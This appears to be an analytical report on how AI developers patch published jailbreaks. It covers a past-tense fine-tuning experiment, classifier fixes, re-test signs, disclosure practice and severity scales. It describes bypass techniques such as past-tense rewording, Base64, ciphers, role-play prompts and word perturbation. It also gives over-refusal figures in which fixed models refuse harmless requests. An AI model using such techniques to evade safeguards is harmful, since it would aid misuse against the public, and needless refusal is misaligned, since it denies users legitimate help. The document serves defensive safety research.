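Developers can stop a particular jailbreak within weeks once they decide to. But a fix aimed at one attack often leaves close variants working, and it tends to make the model refuse harmless requests more often. Developers rarely announce which published attacks they have fixed, so outsiders have to infer the fixes from the model's behavior. The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic resist many kinds of attack, and people disagree about whether this comes from dedicated safety work or from better reasoning.

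### What one fix costs

Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned the January 2024 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service to see whether it could learn to refuse past-tense requests. For training, they chose 50 of the 100 JailbreakBench requests at random and paired 394 past-tense rewordings of them with a short refusal. They kept the other 50 requests for the test.

To keep the model from refusing too often, they added ordinary conversations from a public dataset. They kept the same 394 refusals and varied the number of ordinary conversations so that refusals made up 2% to 30% of the training data. They measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests about the same sensitive topics as the harmful ones. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded within 20 attempts. The second column is calculated from the published proportions.

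| Refusals in the training data | Ordinary conversations | Past tense, GPT-4 judge | Past tense, Llama-3 70B judge | Past tense, refusal-phrase rule | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | none | 74% | 47% | 73% | 3% |
| 2% | about 19,300 | 24% | 10% | 38% | 6% |
| 5% | about 7,500 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 22% |
| 10% | about 3,500 | 2% | 0% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | about 900 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 61% |

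The mildest fix removed about two-thirds of the successes, and the rise in over-refusal from 3% to 6% could be due to chance. The next fix stopped the attack, but the model also refused 22 of the 100 harmless requests. Beyond that point, a higher share of refusals made the model less useful without making it noticeably safer.

Whether the step from 2% to 5% is worth taking depends on who uses the model. Suppose that people send $H$ harmless requests on sensitive topics for every disguised harmful one. Then

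$$\frac{\text{extra wrong refusals}}{\text{extra jailbreaks stopped}} = H \times \frac{22\% - 6\%}{24\% - 0\%} \approx 0.67H$$

If $H$ is 100, the model wrongly refuses 67 more people for each extra jailbreak it stops. Most users of a commercial chatbot are not attackers, so a developer could reasonably prefer the fix that stops fewer jailbreaks.

The figures for the original model, in the first row of the table, must cover all 100 requests, because 47% and 73% are odd and a percentage of 50 requests has to be even. The other rows cover only the 50 requests that Andriushchenko and Flammarion had kept back. This difference doesn't matter for a fall from 74% to 24%, but zero successes in 50 requests is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

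Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect that more data would improve the trade-off between blocking the attack and answering harmless requests. For comparison, they cite Llama-3 8B, which refused 19% of the harmless requests, while the attack still worked on 27% of the harmful ones. The model with the mildest fine-tuning refused fewer harmless requests and resisted the attack about as well.

The experiment shows that fixing the past-tense attack is easy, but not that the fix generalises to other rewordings. The training carried over to unseen past-tense requests, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not test the fine-tuned models on the future tense or any other rewording. They also measured over-refusal on JailbreakBench's harmless requests in their original wording, not on harmless questions about the past. A model trained to refuse 394 historical questions might start refusing ordinary history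 questions, and the over-refusal column would not show it.

### The fixes that developers have documented

OpenAI trains its models on attacks that other models write. For GPT-6 Astra, it describes new robustness training, internal and external jailbreak testing, and fixes for the problems testers found. It also reports that Astra refuses harmless requests less often than GPT-5.6 and handles harmful ones more safely. If so, OpenAI has largely avoided the trade-off in the GPT-3.5 experiment, which is plausible for a developer with far more than 394 examples. But OpenAI says its harmless test requests cover sensitive or easily misread topics, and it doesn't report how often Astra refuses harmless requests written in a cipher or another unusual form.

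OpenAI also trains its reasoning models to recall and apply the relevant safety rules before they answer. Its 2024 paper *Deliberative Alignment* reported that this made models harder to jailbreak and less likely to refuse harmless requests. In principle the method should work well against transformations, because a model that works out what a disguised request means can check it against the rules. It doesn't always help. In their reasoning, the o1 models identified a past-tense request as possibly harmful, then answered it as a question about history.

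Developers can change a filter without retraining the model behind it, and filters have improved a great deal. In 2023, Shen and colleagues tested three publicly available filters on GPT-3.5. Without a filter, prompts from the main groups succeeded on an average of 68.5% of attempts. OpenAI's moderation tool lowered that average by 9.1 points, and the other two lowered it by 3.0 and 1.9 points. In 2025, Anthropic published *Constitutional Classifiers*, which describes filters trained on examples that language models generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. These filters stopped most of the jailbreaks that worked on the unguarded model.

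*Rapid Response* (Peng et al., 2024) proposes a way for developers to react quickly to new attacks. A language model writes many variants of the few jailbreaks the developer has observed, and the developer trains an input filter on all of them. With one observed example of each type of jailbreak, the best filter tested reduced the success rate more than 240-fold for jailbreaks of the same types and more than 15-fold for less familiar ones.

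The best public account of a specific fix is Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The attack was not a published transformation, but Anthropic gives the dates, the result and the drawbacks of its fix, which developers seldom do. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. When the US government learned of their report, it put export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so on 12 June it suspended both models for everyone.

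Anthropic then trained a new classifier on the reported behaviour and restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July. It reports that the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no success rate for close variants, so the 99% figure shows that the fix works against this technique but is little evidence that the model is more resistant to jailbreaks in general.

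When the classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 and several other models could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. Anthropic uses this to argue that the jailbreak was minor. Because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, a re-test through the ordinary product could score its answer as Fable 5's unless the researcher records the notice.

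Anthropic had deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Many jailbreaks get only as far as this margin, so a wide one gives some protection against attacks that nobody has found yet. But it also annoys users, and developers can later narrow it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, announced a change that cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's testing. Within two months of the launch, Anthropic had made one set of filters stricter and another looser. A biology re-test in July and another in late August would have tested two different systems, both called Fable 5.

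### Signs of a specific fix

Outsiders don't directly see how developers fix an attack, but different fixes produce different patterns in re-test results. Each pattern could also have at least one cause other than a fix.

| Result of the re-test | Most likely cause | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| The published form fails, but close variants work | A specific fix | Variants that were stronger than the original to begin with |
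| Many kinds of attack fail together, including unpublished ones | General hardening | A less capable model, empty replies or a stricter judge |
| The model refuses harmless requests in the same form | A fix that reacts to the form and ignores the meaning | A model that cannot read the form |
| A block arrives before the model answers | An input filter | A change in the user's account status |
| The new model resists, but the old snapshot doesn't | New training | A filter that covers only the new model |
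| The old snapshot stops answering too | A filter shared by both models | A change in the user's account status |

GPT-3.5's November 2023 snapshot is the clearest example. Of the 55 prompts that Shen and colleagues had taken from the main groups, 39 now succeeded on fewer than 10% of attempts. The model still refused when the team replaced the harmful question in these failed prompts with a harmless one, such as the result of 1 + 1.

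This small test rules out two explanations. If the snapshot had been responding to the question inside the prompt, it would have done the sum. If OpenAI had made the model more cautious about everything, direct requests should also have succeeded less often, but their success rate stayed at about 41% on all three snapshots. That leaves some mechanism that responded to the text of the jailbreak prompt. Shen and colleagues suspected an "undisclosed safeguard" but could not tell whether it was in the model or in a filter around it. They don't report how often the model refused the harmless questions, so the test is better evidence of the kind of fix than of how widely it applied.

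Changing the wording of the prompts confirmed that much of the fix was specific to that wording. When the researchers altered 5% of the words in the most effective prompt, its success rate rose from 47.7% to 77.8%, and altering 10% raised it to 85.7%. On average, an attacker needed fewer than ten altered versions to beat the original prompt. Across all the prompts, though, altering 10% of the words worked less well than altering 5%, perhaps because heavier changes made some prompts hard to follow. No method brought the average success rate back to its June level, so OpenAI had probably changed something more general as well.

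Developers can block a jailbreak by its form with little harm to ordinary users if those users never write in that form. Shared role-play jailbreak prompts averaged 555 tokens and people copied them from one another, so a model that refuses arithmetic inside one inconveniences almost nobody. Few people write to a chatbot in Base64 either. But everyone uses the past tense, and refusing Zulu would shut out everyone who speaks it. This may be why the role-play prompts became less effective on GPT-3.5 within about a year and Base64 almost never works on recent Claude models, while past-tense rewording still worked on GPT-4o more than a year after publication. This is only a guess, because these cases involve different models and years, and OpenAI may have spent little effort on GPT-4o once newer models had replaced it.

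Maple and colleagues list this kind of fix among the possible reasons three models in their benchmark did better under attack than on direct requests. They recommend reading safety scores alongside capability scores, because a system that does nothing would be perfectly safe.

When many attacks weaken at once, the best check is to use attacks that the developer cannot have trained on. This is the purpose of the unfamiliar attacker that supplies half of OpenAI's fixed jailbreak prompts. If the model refuses a share $s$ of all the prompts, then its refusal rate $h$ on the unfamiliar half must satisfy

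$$h \ge 2s - 1$$

so an overall score of 95% guarantees at least 90% on that half. This is a useful lower limit, but the unfamiliar attacker is still a model that OpenAI chose, and may have habits in common with the familiar ones. New prompts from people are a harder test. The professional testers whom Ford and colleagues hired found no clear improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 on text.

Filters make it especially difficult to tell how a model itself has changed. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a case in which they hid a serious gap. SecureBio, an independent group that assesses biological risks, tested several versions of the model with different safeguards switched on. With the biology classifiers off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests about evading screening on one of SecureBio's benchmarks, although GPT-6 Astra had refused them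 under the same conditions. With all production safeguards on, GPT-6.2 Astra refused every time.

SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October 2026 and received updated versions on 6 November. OpenAI's updated model refused every request on the benchmark even without the classifiers. Anyone testing only the complete system would have seen perfect refusals before and after the update and missed both the weakness and the repair. A specific fix and general hardening would both produce complete refusal on the reported task, so SecureBio's result does not show which one occurred.

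Re-testing an old snapshot can help show whether a developer fixed an attack by training or by filtering. The popular prompts failed on GPT-3.5's November 2023 snapshot but still worked on the June one, so whatever OpenAI had added applied to the new version and not to the whole service. Researchers now need to check the version as well as the model's name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for an August update, covers a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT, while users of Codex, the company's coding tool, stayed on the July version. For a while, two models called GPT-5.6 Sol were in service, and a re-test on one could not establish that the other had the same fix.

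### Dedicated work or better reasoning?

Davies (2025) argues in *State of Jailbreaks* that published attacks have not stopped working as a side effect of progress, as they would have if resistance came mainly from intelligence. Xander Davies's team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, looks for universal jailbreaks in the leading developers' models and reports them. He measures a safeguard by how long the team needs to break it, which he calls a rough metric.

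Davies's team broke one model in about ten minutes with a public attack it already knew. A model released six months later took more than seven hours. Davies considers this real progress, though his team has broken every model it has tried. He credits the gains to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training.

His evidence on capability comes from a competition that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, in which people attacked many models in different situations. He compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. More capable models did slightly better, with an $R^2$ of 0.097. This means that differences in GPQA score accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance. It corresponds to a correlation of

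$$r = \sqrt{0.097} \approx 0.31$$

The $R^2$ is limited evidence because it is calculated across models from different developers, and a developer that can afford to build a very capable model may also spend more on safety. Even the weak link between GPQA scores and resistance would then partly reflect spending. On the other hand, GPQA measures scientific knowledge and reasoning, and some other ability might predict resistance better.

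Davies has stronger evidence from a comparison within a single model. His team needed about five hours to jailbreak it on biological misuse, but only about ten minutes on other harmful topics. The model's general capability was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the thirtyfold difference, but the developer's decision to protect one topic can. The time needed to jailbreak the latest models also varied between providers, from about 30 minutes to about five hours.

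Models may instead resist better because they reason better. The *MetaCipher* results and the o1 models' less useful answers to past-tense requests both give this explanation some support. A model that reasons has a chance to decode the request and recognise what it asks for before answering, a step that is missing in mismatched generalisation.

But reasoning did not protect every model. OpenAI's o4-mini could read most ciphers, and it still answered most of the harmful requests in at least one of them. OpenAI's method also requires the company to write safety rules and train the model to apply them, so its success would be evidence for targeted work too. Most plausibly, reasoning makes a model easier to protect, but the developer still has to do targeted safety work.

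OpenAI's releases in 2026 loosely fit this reading. The August update gave ChatGPT a more capable model, yet OpenAI found that it resisted jailbreaks about as well as its recent predecessors. GPT-6 Astra, released in September after new robustness training, did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI ran the August safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting available to users, where any benefit from reasoning would be smallest, and it describes the jailbreak results as "directional rather than definitive".

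Davies's figures concern experts who spend hours looking for a jailbreak, but most published transformations take minutes to apply. Fixed disguises may have become nearly useless against recent Claude models because researchers had published them years earlier and examples are easy to produce, which is a less impressive reason than the one behind the seven-hour result.

### What developers report about their own re-tests

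Developers are in the best position to repeat old attacks, since they keep their old models and can switch off their own filters. But they publish little that an outsider could match to a known attack. OpenAI's evaluations hub, a web page of safety scores, describes two jailbreak tests. One is StrongREJECT, the academic benchmark from Souly and colleagues, so OpenAI once reported results on a test that other researchers could also run.

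The newer cards rely on private attacks. In August 2026 OpenAI used conversations based on its own staff's attempts to break the models. The GPT-6 Astra card adds fixed prompts from attacking models, which cover biology, violence and cybersecurity. OpenAI also says it tests Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. This regression testing is the closest thing in the card to a re-test of old attacks, but OpenAI doesn't list the jailbreaks or give a success rate for each, so the card doesn't show whether Base64, past-tense rewording or translation into Zulu still works.

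The change makes sense because old tests stop being informative when every new model passes them. OpenAI has dropped some of its older tests of prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model reads) for this reason. Its adaptive attacks also come closer to what a determined person would do. But the change means that nobody outside the company can follow one attack from its publication to its disappearance. OpenAI also warns that scores from different cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, graders and datasets change.

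Direct requests also need regular re-testing, since developers update models between major releases. OpenAI's August card reports results for GPT-5.5 Instant, an everyday ChatGPT model, on difficult requests involving gore. The share of acceptable replies rose from 60.4% in the original version to 79.7% after a May update and 82.7% after a June update. An attack that raised the rate of unacceptable replies by the same number of points in each version would have seemed to weaken over those months, because the rate for direct requests was falling.

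The cards also show where developers concentrate their effort. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms, with extra safeguards on the public form in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) assesses severe risks in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers do not cover fraud, scams or general financial crime, though other classifiers may.

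This focus could explain why Fable 5.1 did much worse on financial and other crime than on cybersecurity in Franco's tests. Most academic benchmarks weight all kinds of harm equally, so a developer could greatly improve its protection against the worst harms while the average attack success rate barely changed.

### Disclosure

Security researchers usually tell a company about a flaw before publishing it, so that the company can fix it first. Jailbreak researchers have done this inconsistently, and the responses have varied. Shen and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, three other model developers and FlowGPT, a website where people shared jailbreak prompts. By the time they submitted their paper, LMSYS was the only developer that had acknowledged the report, though FlowGPT's security team was investigating. The oldest of the five most effective prompts had by then been online for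 more than 240 days.

Yong and colleagues also gave developers advance warning, as did Mukhopadhyay. Andriushchenko and Flammarion released their code and successful prompts but do not mention warning developers. These cases are too few and too varied to show whether an early warning leads to a faster fix.

Developers respond much faster when researchers work with them before a release. OpenAI fixed the gap in GPT-6.2 Astra about a week after SecureBio reported it. Davies's team has found attacks and helped fix them, working with OpenAI on GPT-5 and with Anthropic on its classifiers. But the public may never learn what the attack was, so nobody else can later re-test whether it works again.

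Researchers and developers also disagree about what needs fixing. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch. Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. Academic judges score only whether the model gave a harmful answer, but a company may also consider whether the answer helped anyone.

Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes, and how easily someone could find it. A published transformation would get the top score for being easy to find, and probably a high one for taking little effort. But if a jailbreak scores zero for taking an attacker beyond existing tools, the scoring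 stops and it counts as informational.

A widely known attack could therefore keep working for a long time without the developer regarding it as a failure. The rating can also change while the model stays the same. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak that finds a famous software flaw is severe in 2021, when no other tool could find it, but harmless today, when every scanner can. The scale is an early draft and covers only cybersecurity, so it is a guide to Anthropic's reasoning but not to how the company would treat other cases, such as a cipher that obtains hate speech. Anthropic has also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5.

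JailbreakBench requires researchers to release their attack prompts, which made it possible to replay them on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. But a developer can also train on public prompts, which raises the model's score without necessarily making it more resistant to other attacks. Distinguishing this from a real improvement requires testing variants of the prompts.

Maple and colleagues withhold the MLCommons benchmark's prompts, templates, code and attack names to prevent misuse and to stop developers from tuning their models to the test. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can see the full evidence under controlled conditions, but everyone else has to rely on the reported scores. One member organisation has already reviewed the attack code.

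They also withhold each model's results by type of attack, because their judge makes too many errors to give reliable margins of error. They plan to publish these figures once the judge improves. Until then, the benchmark can show that a model does worse under attack, but not, for example, whether it resists ciphers but is vulnerable to role-play, a difference that would point to a specific fix.

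Published attacks are harder to fix in open-weight models. A company that runs its own model can retrain it or add a filter. The developer of an open-weight model can release a safer successor but cannot repair the copies people have already downloaded, so an attack that works on those copies will keep working for as long as people run them.
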